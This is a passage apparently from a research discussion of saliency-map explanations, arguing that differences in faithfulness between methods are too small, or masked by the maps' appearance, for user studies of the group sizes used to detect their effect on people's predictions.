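$$0.075 + 0.5\,(1 - o)$$

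| Overlap (%) | Deletion score in this example | People's accuracy in the experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.075 | 69.0 |
| 85 | 0.150 | 62.5 |
| 70 | 0.225 | 54.4 |
| 55 | 0.300 | 52.5 |

Each step changes the deletion score by 0.075. On ResNet50, the best and worst of the four methods in the original *RISE* comparison differed by only 0.035. This is only a rough guide, because the scores come from different models. But if real methods differ by less than the step from 100 to 85 per cent, groups of 30 people have little chance of detecting the effect, since groups of 51 were too small to show whether even the full step has an effect.

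The effect of faithfulness can also stay hidden if all the methods in a comparison are so inaccurate that nobody can learn from their maps, or if all the maps are accurate enough and people tolerate small errors. Either could make people's predictions similarly accurate across groups, as happened with the leaves in the experiment by Colin and colleagues.

Neither reason explains the husky results, where the choice of method mattered a great deal. The maps' appearance may have caused this, or a difference in faithfulness that the deletion score did not detect.

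Appearance can hide the benefit of faithfulness even if it has no systematic relation to it. Suppose differences in faithfulness change people's accuracy by a standard deviation of 2 points across methods, while unrelated differences in appearance change it by 6. The correlation between faithfulness and accuracy is then

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 6^2}} \approx 0.32$$

Researchers would need to test about 76 methods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this correlation, even with a perfect measure of faithfulness and no random error in people's scores. They would need more with an imperfect measure such as the deletion score.

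A more efficient approach is to take maps from one real method, corrupt them in steps while keeping their appearance the same, and measure the deletion score and people's predictions at each step. Dong Nguyen's experiment did this for text but did not test whether people could apply what they had learned to new inputs without a map.
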